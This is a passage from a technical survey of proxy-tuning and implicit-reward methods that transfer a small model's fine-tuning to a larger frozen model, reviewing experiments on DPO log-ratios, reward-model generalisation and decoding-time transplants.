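*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments from *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) on how tightly training should hold a model to its reference. A smaller KL penalty generally improved performance, but when the penalty was too small, the tuned model gave drastically different probabilities to a few specific tokens and its performance collapsed. Because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, a few such tokens could decide a ranking regardless of the rest of the response.

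Xiao and colleagues also describe several later methods that train on preferences without a reference model, mostly to save memory. One can still compute a log-ratio after such training, but the training did not fit the ratio to the preferences, so only experiments can show whether it ranks responses well.

### A small pair scoring a larger model's answers

Yuan and colleagues found far less dependence on the reference than the RewardBench results would suggest. They sampled eight solutions to each of about 33,000 mathematics problems and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give correct solutions a higher log-ratio than incorrect ones. They then used the log-ratio to choose among solutions to 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, giving each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step. Some of the solutions came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so the small pair scored solutions from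 a model nearly nine times its size.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each scoring method chose one of 64 solutions. The first row gives the accuracy of a single solution with no selection.

| Scoring method | Mistral 7B's solutions | Llama 8B's solutions | Llama 70B's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama 8B before this training, no reference | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 |
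| DPO, with the reference | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 |
| DPO, reference dropped when scoring | 27.8 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
| DPO, no reference in training or scoring | 25.6 | 58.2 | 74.0 |

Dropping the reference when scoring changed each result by at most one point, or five problems, which could easily be chance. Yuan and colleagues also tried training without a reference and then scoring with one. This averaged 50.2% over all their tests, compared with 50.4% when they used the reference for both. So in this case the log-ratio still ranked solutions well even though training had not used it.

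Yuan and colleagues attribute this result to the reference model already being good at mathematics. It gives correct steps a high probability and wrong steps a low one, so dividing by it removes some useful information. In RewardBench, accuracy on Reasoning also held up without the reference. The two papers appear to conflict mostly because Yuan and colleagues did not test refusals or trick questions.

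In the last column, selection with the full log-ratio raised accuracy from 63.2% to 72.2%, but the 8-billion-parameter model had already reached 71.0% before any of this training. The reward that the training added therefore accounts for only 1.2 of the 9 points. On Mistral's solutions, the same training added 10.4 points. The experiment shows that a small model can help choose among a larger model's answers, but it hardly tests whether the effect of tuning carries over.

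Rewards trained with two other methods became less accurate on the 70-billion-parameter model's solutions as the number of candidates grew. One method used a cross-entropy loss, which treats each solution separately as correct or incorrect. Its accuracy on the large model's solutions fell from 70.6% with 4 candidates to 67.2% with 64, but on Mistral's solutions it rose from 18.8% to 28.0%. The other method, KTO, also learns from unpaired labels. Its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 67.2% on the large model's solutions and improved slightly on those of the smaller models. With more candidates, there are more chances that a flawed reward will give a wrong solution a high score.

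This problem seems avoidable when a small pair scores a larger model. The cross-entropy version rose from 69.4% to 72.0% with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions for each training problem. DPO, which always compares a correct solution with an incorrect one, stayed between 71% and 73%.

### How well implicit rewards generalise

A transplant applies the reward to responses that the small model might never have written, so accuracy outside the training data matters more than accuracy within it. The size of the pair also matters. Lambert and colleagues compared Tülu 2 models with the same DPO training at three sizes, and the overall scores were 71.7% at 7 billion parameters, 73.4% at 13 billion and 76.1% at 70 billion. Most of the gain was on Safety, where accuracy rose from 73.3% to 83.9%. The Qwen 1.5 models showed no steady improvement with size, but the doubt about their reference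 makes their results hard to interpret.

The Tülu figures suggest that a small pair's implicit reward ranks responses only a little less accurately than a large pair's. They don't show that the two agree on individual responses, because models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes.

RewardBench also includes older collections of human preferences. On these, the Tülu and Zephyr DPO models scored between 48% and 54%, while the leading explicit reward models scored between 71% and 75%. An explicit reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that gives a whole response a single score, and it needs no reference model. Some of the explicit models had trained on data from the same collections, but Starling-RM-34B had not, and it scored 71.4%.

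Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made a fairer comparison by training both types on the same preferences. They started from three instruction-tuned models, trained each on three preference datasets in turn, and tested it on unseen examples from that dataset and on five other datasets. Averaging their results over the three training sets gives these accuracies:

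| Starting model | Same dataset: implicit (%) | Same dataset: explicit (%) | Other datasets: implicit (%) | Other datasets: explicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

Implicit and explicit reward models did about equally well on familiar data. On other datasets, the explicit model scored higher in more than 90% of the comparisons, usually by a few points. This gap is much smaller than the one in RewardBench, so differences in training data probably explain much of the RewardBench gap. Within the Gemma family, the gap was 3.7 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger one. That is a concern for transplants, which rely on small models, but two sizes of one family are weak evidence.

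Another of their experiments is closer to adding a small model's reward to a larger model. They trained Gemma 2B on the UltraFeedback dataset, then had Llama 3 8B write new responses to prompts from it. GPT-4 judged which response in each pair was better. The prompts were similar to those used in training, but the responses came from a larger model of another family. The implicit reward was again less accurate than the explicit one.

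As a possible reason for the gap, Lin and colleagues mention a conjecture from earlier work that learning to generate good responses is harder than learning to tell good from bad. Another possible reason is that an implicit reward adds up the log-ratios of individual tokens. If tuning made one wording more probable, a paraphrase may get a different score because it uses other tokens. An explicit model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole text, which may depend less on the exact words. Lin and colleagues did not vary the reference, so their results can't show how much of the gap comes from it.

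Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that reward models score about 20 points lower on its new prompts than on the original RewardBench. The 2024 RewardBench accuracies are therefore better evidence of how the models compare with each other than of how reliable they are.

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes to the wording or format of a text make reward models less confident in the better response. They tested 26 models, including some trained with DPO, on ten kinds of change. On chat prompts, replacing words with synonyms caused a statistically significant loss of confidence for 20 of the 26 models. Tülu 2 DPO 13B was one of four models with no significant loss under any of the ten changes.

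SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, another DPO-trained chat model, had the largest losses of all 26 models when responses were longer or had more formatting. Two models with opposite results are not enough to tell whether implicit rewards generally depend more on wording than explicit rewards do. A model can also have stable confidence without being accurate, because one that barely preferred the better response to begin with has less confidence to lose.

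### Why good rankings do not guarantee good generation

Yuan and colleagues also had their trained models solve the problems themselves. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 45.2% of the problems before training and 25.8% after DPO, although the DPO version was the best scorer on average. The KTO version was the worst scorer and the only one that solved more problems than before training, at 46.6%.

A scoring test compares only the responses it contains. Xiao and colleagues explain that DPO trains on the difference between two responses, and that the probability of the better response often falls during training. The ranking stays correct as long as the worse response's probability falls further. The lost probability can go to responses that were in neither the training data nor the test.

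An invented example with three responses shows how this could affect a transplant.

| Response | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio | Large base | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.600 | 0.54 |
| Bad answer | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.399 | 0.07 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.01 | 0.88 | 88 | 0.001 | 0.39 |

The reward ranks the good answer above the bad one, so it would get a perfect score on a test with only those two responses. After the transplant, the large model writes irrelevant text 39% of the time, up from 0.1%. If the large base model had given that text a probability of one in a million instead of 0.1%, the model would write it less than 0.1% of the time after the transplant. The damage therefore depends on the large model as well as the reward, so a test of the small pair alone cannot predict it.

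Poor generation by the small tuned model does not prove its reward is bad either. In the earlier example with one right and one wrong answer, the small tuned model was wrong more than half the time, yet its log-ratio transferred perfectly. Yuan and colleagues' DPO model scored 25.8%, but its reward may still be useful, depending on which responses gained probability during training.

Scoring tests do predict performance in some other uses. Lin and colleagues used each type of reward to pick the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, then trained Gemma 2B on those pairs for two rounds. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 10.1% to 11.1% with the implicit reward and to 13.9% with the explicit one, which had also generalised better in the ranking tests.

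Zang and colleagues found that reward models' audit results correlated strongly with later training results. They chose five reward models that had done well in the audit and five that had done badly, and used each to train one model on ordinary prompts and responses and another on altered ones. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the worse the model trained on altered text performed against its counterpart, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing reward models from the two extremes probably made the correlation stronger than it would be among typical reward models.

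## Decoding experiments with a larger frozen base model

The experiments below keep the large model's parameters frozen. In most of them, the decoder adds the log-ratio between the small tuned and reference models at each token. Researchers then score the finished responses. These scores can show whether the combined model beats the small tuned model and how close it comes to a directly tuned large model, but they give little information about whether the small models' implicit reward ranks the large model's responses correctly.

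### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues tested their method in 2023 on three families of models.

| Family | Small pair | Large base model | Large tuned model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Llama 7B and Vicuna 7B | 65B | Vicuna 33B |
| Llama 2 | 7B base and chat | 70B | 70B chat |
| Falcon | 7B base and instruct | 180B | 180B chat |

Each combination answered 256 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 256 everyday requests from a dialogue dataset that Anthropic released. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and estimated the probability that a critical user would be satisfied with it.

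Averaged over model families and datasets, the transplant gained nearly 70% of the difference in factuality between the small tuned model and the large one. It gained a smaller share of the difference in helpfulness. The Llama 1 figures probably somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the transplant used a 65B base model and the largest Vicuna available for comparison was 33B.

The reverse combination, which adds a large pair's log-ratio to a small base model, mostly improved helpfulness. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that factual knowledge comes mainly from pretraining a larger model and helpfulness mainly from fine-tuning a larger one.

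That second finding is bad news for a transplant. If tuning changed both sizes by the same log-ratio, the reverse combination would simply be the small tuned model:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}base}}\;\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{large\text{-}tuned}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{large\text{-}base}}}=\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}base}}\;\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}tuned}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}base}}}=\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}tuned}}.$$

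It would then score 0 on both measures. Because it scored higher on helpfulness, the two pairs' log-ratios must differ in ways that affect the answers. The pairs may differ partly in how they divide the same total reward among tokens, which affects the output because the decoder normalises at every step.

The large base model substantially affects relatively few tokens. In a sample answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, the transplant and the small tuned model gave nearly the same probabilities for most words but very different ones at part of the calorie figure. Mitchell and colleagues used this to speed up decoding. The small tuned model drafts a block of tokens, the other two models check it in one pass, and the decoder keeps the draft up to the first disagreement. With the Llama 2 models, this raised the speed from about 6 tokens per second to between 14 and 15 without changing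 the output.

### Extreme ratios and the reliability of the judge

Dividing by a very small probability can produce a very large ratio, as it did for the junk tokens in Christian and colleagues' comparison. Suppose the ratio for such a token is 100 and the large base model assigns it a probability of 0.0001. The product is 0.01, so the token now appears about once in every hundred such steps. The ratio is mostly noise, because training does little to make the small models' very low probabilities accurate.

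Mitchell and colleagues tried to counter this with a filter. They found the smallest set of tokens that made up a given share of the small tuned model's probability, such as 95%. They applied the ratio of the large base model's probability to the small base model's only to tokens in that set, and set the ratio to one for the rest, so those tokens kept the small tuned model's probability.

| Share of probability in the set | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness (%) |
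|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

Over 256 prompts, 0.300 errors per prompt is about 77 errors, and a count of that size would vary by about 9 by chance. The other rows correspond to 74, 90 and 89 errors. The test therefore can't show that the mild filter helped, and it is only weak evidence that the stronger ones did harm. They might do harm by removing the large model's influence where the small tuned model assigns the right fact a low probability.

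The factuality results also depend on GPT-4's ability to check facts. Mitchell and colleagues had GPT-4 and crowdworkers check 100 answers from a Falcon model for errors. The two agreed on whether an answer contained any error 61% of the time. GPT-4 found errors in about half the answers, so random guesses would have agreed with it 50% of the time. The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements themselves and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 points. GPT-4 was probably the better checker, but at that rate it was still wrong on about 9 of the 100 answers, plus any where both made the same mistake.

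### Proxy-tuning on standard benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested the method on established benchmarks, most of which don't need a language model as judge. In their main experiment, they added the Llama 2 7B pair's log-ratio to the 13B and 70B base models. Averaged over five tests, this closed 91.1% of the gap between the base model and the matching chat model at 13B, and 88.1% at 70B. On the toxicity test, one of the five, the share of toxic continuations fell from about 70% to almost zero at both sizes.

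These averages use the large base model as the starting point, and that model often fails to answer the question at all. The small tuned model is a harder starting point. The table gives the share from each starting point for the 70B model, calculated from the published scores. The last four rows come from separate experiments with pairs tuned for a single task or for code.

| Test | Large base | Small tuned | Transplant | Large, tuned directly | Gap closed from large base | Gap closed from small tuned |
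|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open instructions) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| GSM (arithmetic word problems) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | n/a |
| TriviaQA, task tuning | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% | 95% |
| GSM, task tuning | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% | 49% |
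| CodexEval (code) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% | 9% |
| DS-1000 (code) | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% | −21% |

The transplant beat the small tuned model in every row but the last. It usually fell well short of direct tuning, with the largest shortfalls on arithmetic and code. The base model's main problem on AlpacaFarm is that it doesn't follow instructions, so almost any competent chat tuning closes most of the gap.

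At 70B, 92.3% of the transplant's open-ended answers to TruthfulQA were truthful, compared with 85.8% of the chat model's. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning may damage a model's knowledge and that a transplant avoids this because it leaves the parameters unchanged. But the chat model led by nine points on the multiple-choice version of the benchmark. On the open-ended version, the small chat model also scored higher than the large one, so some of the transplant's lead may come from the small model's way of answering.

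The task-tuning rows are the cleanest comparison, because Liu and colleagues tuned every size themselves on the same examples. At 70B, the trivia result nearly matches direct tuning. Trivia answers are short, so normalising at each step has few chances to introduce errors, and the large base model supplies most of the facts. At 13B, however, the transplant scored 55.9%, compared with 55.8% for the small tuned model and 59.5% for direct tuning, so it closed only 3% of the gap between the two tuned models.

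Tuning also taught the small model to put its final answer after four hash signs. More than 99.7% of the transplant's answers followed this format, although only the small model had been tuned on it. Format is probably the easiest thing to transfer, because the right format doesn't depend on model size.

For code, the small tuned model was CodeLlama 7B Python, which is Llama 2 7B after much more training on code. The transplant did worse than this model alone at 13B, and also at 70B on DS-1000. Liu and colleagues suspect that general pretraining at a larger scale adds little once a model has specialised. A related explanation, from the earlier derivation for supervised tuning, is that the log-ratio corrects coding errors that the larger base model doesn't make.

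In their last experiment, Liu and colleagues updated GPT-3.5 with more recent news. They trained Llama 2 7B on articles related to a set of multiple-choice news questions, which raised its accuracy on the questions from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the log-ratio between the tuned and untuned Llama models raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. The tuned Llama model was much less accurate than GPT-3.5, so its answers alone could not have produced the gain, but what it had learned still helped. Each answer was a single letter, so this test also avoids the error caused by normalising before the rest of a response has been generated. They did not compare the result with a directly tuned GPT-3.5.

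### Scoring chunks instead of tokens

Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use the small pair's log-ratio to score chunks of text. The large model writes several candidate chunks, and the search continues from those with the highest scores. The large model's log-probabilities are not part of the score, so it influences the result only through the candidates it writes.

As with the chunks described earlier, the small model's predictions affect the score only at the end of each chunk. The search also comes closer than the other decoding methods to testing whether the small reward ranks the large model's text correctly. If one chunk covers the whole response, the search picks the highest-scoring of several finished answers, as in the experiment where Yuan and colleagues' 8B pair was used to choose among a 70B model's solutions. Picking the highest score favors high-scoring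 responses more strongly than the transplant formula, which only makes them more probable, so flaws in the reward have more effect.

### Reasoning learned through reinforcement learning

Later experiments try to transfer long, step-by-step reasoning. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that reinforcement learning changes output probabilities in largely the same way at every model size, which is the assumption behind a transplant. They used Qwen 2.5 models from a public project that applies reinforcement learning directly to base models. Mathematics is a favourable case in theory, since whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the model's size.

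With a 14B pair and a 32B target, the transplant closed 84.8% of the gap to the directly tuned 32B model, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues also took 50 solutions to MATH500 benchmark problems, written by the directly tuned 32B model, and checked at each token whether the base model's first choice would have been the same. The base model's first choice matched 95.2% of the tokens, and a transplant's matched 96.4%.

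They take the high agreement as evidence that reinforcement learning changes only a few important tokens, such as those that begin a check or a new approach. But the transplant did not match direct tuning very closely on those few tokens. The base model disagreed with the directly tuned model on 4.8% of tokens and the transplant on 3.6%, so the transplant removed only about a quarter of the disagreements. Many of the rest may be harmless differences in wording. A transplant can therefore score close to direct tuning on a benchmark and still often differ from it at the tokens that tuning changed.

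Repeated sampling also suggests that the transplant is not a faithful copy of the directly tuned model. When Ouyang and colleagues drew up to 32 solutions per problem, the transplant solved at least as many problems as the directly tuned model on every benchmark. They suggest that combining several models makes the solutions more varied. Such variety would be useful, but a faithful copy would not have done better than the directly tuned model.

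They also compared the log-ratios of different model sizes directly. At each token of the same kind of solution, they computed the cosine similarity between two pairs' changes in logits, taken as vectors over the whole vocabulary. Transplants closed more of the gap when the similarity was higher. This is the most direct test of the transplant's central assumption, but the measure isn't ideal. Adding the same number to every logit changes the cosine but not the predictions, and most entries in the vectors belong to tokens that neither model would write.

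In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) used a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on worked solutions from its R1 reasoning model. Adding that model's log-ratio to Qwen 2.5 32B raised the average over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and code from 35.0% to 42.5%. The small tuned model alone averaged 33.1%.

They report that this closes 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B and 30% of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The 30% is the fairer figure because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B belongs to the same set of models as the small tuned one and learned from the same teacher. The developers of s1.1-32B used only 1,000 examples, so adding the DeepSeek pair's implicit reward doesn't imitate that training.

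Zhang and colleagues also tried small models tuned with reinforcement learning. One pair raised the 32B base model's score by 2.9 points on each of two years of AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year. Another pair raised the score of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which already reasons at length, by 1.7 and 2.9 points. With eight attempts per problem, 1.7 points is 4 more correct attempts out of 240. There was no 32B model tuned with the same reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how much of the tuning's effect transferred.

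### When a better small model makes a worse transplant

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve their small tuned model with more training, and their results show that a good model does not necessarily give a good log-ratio. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the large base model scored 57.2% and the original transplant scored 62.2%.

| Further training of the small model | Transplant's score on AMC23 (%) |
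|---|---|
| None | 62.2 |
| Imitate the large model's correct solutions | 44.7 |
| Imitate its own correct solutions | 55.6 |
| Imitate R1's correct solutions | 60.9 |
| Preference pairs from its own solutions | 58.8 |
| Preference pairs from both models' solutions | 63.7 |

Training the small model to imitate either the large model's solutions or its own made it better at solving problems alone, but both transplants did worse than the large base model with no reward added. The 44.7% is what one would expect from the double counting described earlier. The small model had to change a great deal to imitate the large one, and the log-ratio included all of that change. The large model didn't need it because it already wrote solutions of that kind.

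The best result came from pairing a correct solution from one model with a wrong solution to the same problem from the other. The correct solution, sometimes the large model's and sometimes the small model's, was the preferred one. This teaches the small model where the large one needs correcting, but it requires solutions from the large model. Over all six benchmarks, the gain was about one percentage point, from 42.5% to 43.5%.

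Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025) compare supervised and reinforcement tuning more directly in *ProxyThinker*, using models that answer questions about images. They tuned a 2B Qwen model twice on the same 15,000 spatial reasoning examples, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning, and added each log-ratio to a 7B model at half weight. The scores are for CV-Bench, a test of counting, depth and distance.

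| Model | Accuracy on CV-Bench (%) |
|---|---|
| 2B, supervised tuning | 61.0 |
| 2B, reinforcement learning | 58.4 |
| 7B, no tuning on these examples | 62.7 |
| 7B plus the supervised pair | 62.5 |
| 7B plus the reinforcement pair | 66.3 |
| 7B, supervised tuning | 63.4 |

The supervised 2B model did better alone than the one trained with reinforcement learning, but adding the supervised model's log-ratio did not improve the 7B model. Adding the log-ratio from reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's score by 3.6 points. This agrees with the earlier algebra, in which a fixed reward transfers to the larger model but corrections to the small model's errors do not. The 2B model made many such errors before tuning, when it scored 1.3% on depth questions and the 7B model scored 60.3%.

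The result supports only tentative conclusions. Supervised tuning improved the 7B model by only 0.7 points, so the supervised pair had little to transfer. There was also no 7B model trained with the same reinforcement learning for comparison.

In their larger experiments, Xiao and colleagues added three 7B pairs to instruction-tuned Qwen models with 32B and 72B parameters. The directly tuned models used for comparison are all from the VL-Rethinker series, so they match only one of the three pairs. Based on average scores over five benchmarks, that pair closed 93% of the gap between the instruction-tuned and directly tuned models at 32B, and 45% at 72B. The 93% is less impressive than it seems, because direct tuning improved the 32B model by only 1.8 points on average.

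Xiao and colleagues emphasise a different result, in which the OpenVLThinker pair raised the 32B model's score on a visual mathematics test from 38.4% to 40.8%, slightly above VL-Rethinker-32B's. Tuning had improved OpenVLThinker's own score on that test by only 0.2 points, so they argue that the pair transferred reasoning habits rather than knowledge. But the same pair lowered the 72B model's score by 1.9 points, which makes the first result less convincing. No pair notably improved scores on MMMU, a test that requires a lot of subject knowledge.

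### Pairs and targets from different families

A small pair can also help a model from another family, as in the OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 experiment mentioned earlier. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* combines models with different vocabularies by converting their predictions into probabilities for the next byte of text.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B base | OLMo 2 1B tuned | Transplant |
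|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (instructions) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The transplant beat the small tuned model by more than 24 points on arithmetic and exam questions. It only matched the small model on AlpacaEval 2, so the larger base model added nothing that the judge rewarded there. The base model's 27.8% on MMLU is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it scored poorly partly because it didn't answer in the required way. The small pair could fix that, allowing the large model's knowledge to show in its answers. Without a Llama model tuned on OLMo's data for comparison, we can't tell how close the transplant came to direct tuning.

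Zhang and colleagues handled different vocabularies by matching each token to the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary. Their 1.5B Qwen pair improved the MATH500 scores of instruction-tuned Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models with 32B to 70B parameters, by up to 25.9 points for EXAONE. These models were already tuned for chat, so the experiment adds reasoning to a finished assistant rather than replacing the tuning of a base model.

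### The weight on the small pair

Most of these methods can multiply the log-ratio by a weight, which has the same role as the exponent in Zhu and colleagues' formula. Xiao and colleagues tried every weight from 0.1 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1 on the 32B model. Weights up to 1.0 mostly improved accuracy over the 32B model alone. Above 1.0, accuracy fell towards that of the small tuned model.

They conclude that a heavy weight lets the small tuned model dominate, and they plot that model as the result for an infinite weight. The trend is real, but the small tuned model isn't quite the right limit. As the weight grows, the formula favours the token with the highest ratio of tuned to reference probability, which the small tuned model might not choose. In this invented example, the large and small base models assign the same probabilities.

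| Token | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.399 | 0.490 | 1.23 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.010 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.89 |

The small tuned model outputs token C 1% of the time, but at a weight of 4 the transplant outputs it 90% of the time. A transplant with a large weight can therefore do worse than either model, and a score close to the small tuned model's doesn't mean that the transplant behaves like it.

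The best weight varies between experiments. Ouyang and colleagues got their highest accuracy on MATH500 at 0.5, though weights from 0.3 to 1.5 worked reasonably well, and they used 1.0 for their main results. Zhang and colleagues found 1.0 best. For Xiao and colleagues' VL-Rethinker pair, using the best weight for each benchmark scored one or two points higher than using the default of 0.5. Choosing a weight on the benchmark used to report the result makes such gains look larger than they would be on new questions.

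### Changing the size of the pair or the target

The table below lists the share of the gap that each transplant closed. In every row except the first, the gap is between the large model before the transplant and the directly tuned one.

| Experiment | Small pair | Large model | Task | Gap closed | Tuning of the large comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | 7B | 65B to 180B | Factuality of chat answers | Nearly 70%, from the small tuned model | Similar chat data; only 33B for Llama 1 |
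| Liu and colleagues | 7B | 13B; 70B | Instructions | 91%; 88% | Same chat series |
| Liu and colleagues | 7B | 13B; 70B | Trivia and arithmetic | 84%; 87% | Same data |
| Liu and colleagues | 7B | 13B; 70B | Code | 63%; 30% | Same code series |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.5B; 7B; 14B | 32B | Mathematics | 27%; 63%; 85% | Same project |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 7B | 14B | Mathematics | 84% | Same project |
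| Zhang and colleagues | 1.5B | 32B | Mathematics, science, code | 30% | Same teacher and series |
| Xiao and colleagues | 7B | 32B; 72B | Visual reasoning | 93%; 45% | Same series |
| Byte-level proxy-tuning | 1B | 8B | Instructions, arithmetic, exams | Unknown | None |

Ouyang and colleagues varied the size of the pair while keeping the 32B target fixed, which is the best way to see how much the small model's limits matter. Larger pairs closed much more of the gap. The 27% for the 1.5B pair uses a corrected share for one benchmark, Minerva. The published share is 84.1%, but the accuracies beside it give 32.5%. The 1.5B pair was also at a disadvantage because it was tested with a different prompt from the one used in its training. Zhang and colleagues also report steady improvement with larger pairs.

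A larger pair's tuned model is also better at mathematics, which could explain the trend even if its log-ratio transfers no better. Averaging the accuracies over the six benchmarks gives some idea:

| Pair | Small tuned model alone (%) | 32B plus the pair (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 50.9 | 53.7 | 2.8 |
| 14B | 53.5 | 56.2 | 2.7 |

The 32B base model averaged 45.3%, and the directly tuned 32B model averaged 58.8%. When the implicit reward added to the 32B base model came from the 14B pair instead of the 7B pair, the combined score rose by about as much as the score of the small tuned model alone, so the advantage of using the 32B base model stayed about the same. The 32B base model with the 7B pair's reward scored almost the same as the directly tuned 14B model alone.

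When the pair stayed the same and the target was larger, the share of the gap closed fell in four of the five comparisons in the table. The exception was task tuning on trivia and arithmetic. Ouyang and colleagues think that too large a difference in ability makes the transfer less effective. In their case, the transplant's score still rose from 52.0% with the 14B target to 53.7% with the 32B one, but the share fell because direct tuning gained more from the larger model.

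## Experiments that train the reward against a different base

In most of the decoding experiments, researchers tuned the small model alone and added the large one only when generating text. If the small reference model causes errors, fitting the reward to a different base model should change the results. Chijiwa and colleagues train an explicit reward network together with a frozen "source" base model. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) use Consistent Proxy Tuning (*CPT*), which trains a small model with the large target model's logits in the loss.

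Both methods, like ordinary supervised tuning, adjust a reward $r$ until the normalised product $\pi_{\mathrm{fit}}(y\mid x)\exp r(x,y)$ predicts the training answers well, where $\pi_{\mathrm{fit}}$ is the base model in the training loss. To use the reward, one replaces $\pi_{\mathrm{fit}}$ with the large base model.

| Method | Base model in the training loss | Models that run at use | For a new large model |
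|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log-ratio | Small base | Large base, small tuned, small base | Reuse the reward |
| Portable Reward Tuning | Source base | Large base, reward network | Reuse the reward |
| Consistent Proxy Tuning | Large target | Large base, small tuned, small base | Train again |

If training matches the data distribution $p$ exactly, the earlier log-odds formula for supervised tuning holds with $\pi_{\mathrm{fit}}$ in place of the small base model:

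$$\text{log-odds}_{\mathrm{use}}=\text{log-odds}_{p}+\left(\text{log-odds}_{\mathrm{large}}-\text{log-odds}_{\mathrm{fit}}\right).$$

Using the large model as the base in the loss removes the error in brackets. In the earlier 70/30 example, the large base model already matches the data. An explicit reward trained against the small base still raises answer A from 70% to 84%, as the ordinary log-ratio does, while one trained against the large base leaves it at 70%.

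### An explicit reward fitted to a source base

In Portable Reward Tuning, the reward network starts as a copy of the frozen source model, and its outputs serve as the rewards. For a correct answer $y^{*}$, the usual supervised loss then becomes

$$-r(x,y^{*})+\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{source}}}\left[\exp r(x,y)\right].$$

The source model doesn't have to run after training, but the average in the second term depends on its probabilities. The network therefore learns large rewards for correct answers that were unlikely under the source model and small ones for answers that were already likely.

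The reward network's starting point may make the result depend on the small model in a way that the ordinary log-ratio doesn't. Before tuning, the two small checkpoints are identical, so their log-ratio is zero, but an untrained reward network outputs the source model's logits. Suppose the source model gives the right city a probability of 0.2 and the wrong one 0.8, while the large model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Before training, adding the log-ratio to the large model leaves the right city at 0.90, but adding the explicit reward lowers it to 0.69. Training should shrink this effect, because counting the source model's predictions twice also makes the training answers harder to predict, but the effect could persist on questions unlike the training data.

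Chijiwa and colleagues compared their method with emulated fine-tuning, the ordinary log-ratio method of Mitchell and colleagues. For vision, they used CLIP models, which match images with text, to classify images into narrow categories such as car types and bird species. Some targets were larger than the source, and others had newer pretraining data. For language, they used the Tülu 2 instruction data with Llama, Qwen and Falcon models, and tested the results on GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following instructions. In one series, they trained the reward with Qwen2-0.5B and added it to Qwen2.5 models of several sizes.

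The reported accuracy is comparable to that of emulated fine-tuning overall. This is expected from the algebra, since both methods fit the reward to the same source base, so the comparison can't show how much damage a wrong reference does. Proposition 3.2, the guarantee for a change of base, also helps little here because it is informative only when the two bases are similar.

The clearer benefit is faster inference. Llama 2 13B took 26.0 milliseconds per token alone, 39.8 with the two 7B models, and 27.8 with the 7B reward network. The saving was smaller for Llama 3 8B with 1B models, which took 17.1, 24.4 and 22.7 milliseconds in the same three setups. In two vision tests, training the reward took 21% and 30% longer per batch than ordinary fine-tuning and used about 2% more memory.

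On HumanEval, a test of writing code, the reward helped the Llama and Qwen2.5 targets but made Falcon3 7B and 10B score lower than they did untuned. Chijiwa and colleagues point out that tuning had barely improved the 1B source model's coding, so they think the reward had learned nothing useful about code and acted as noise. The reward's starting point may explain the lower scores. A reward network that learned nothing would still add the 1B model's predictions to the larger model's, whereas a log-ratio that learned nothing would stay near zero.

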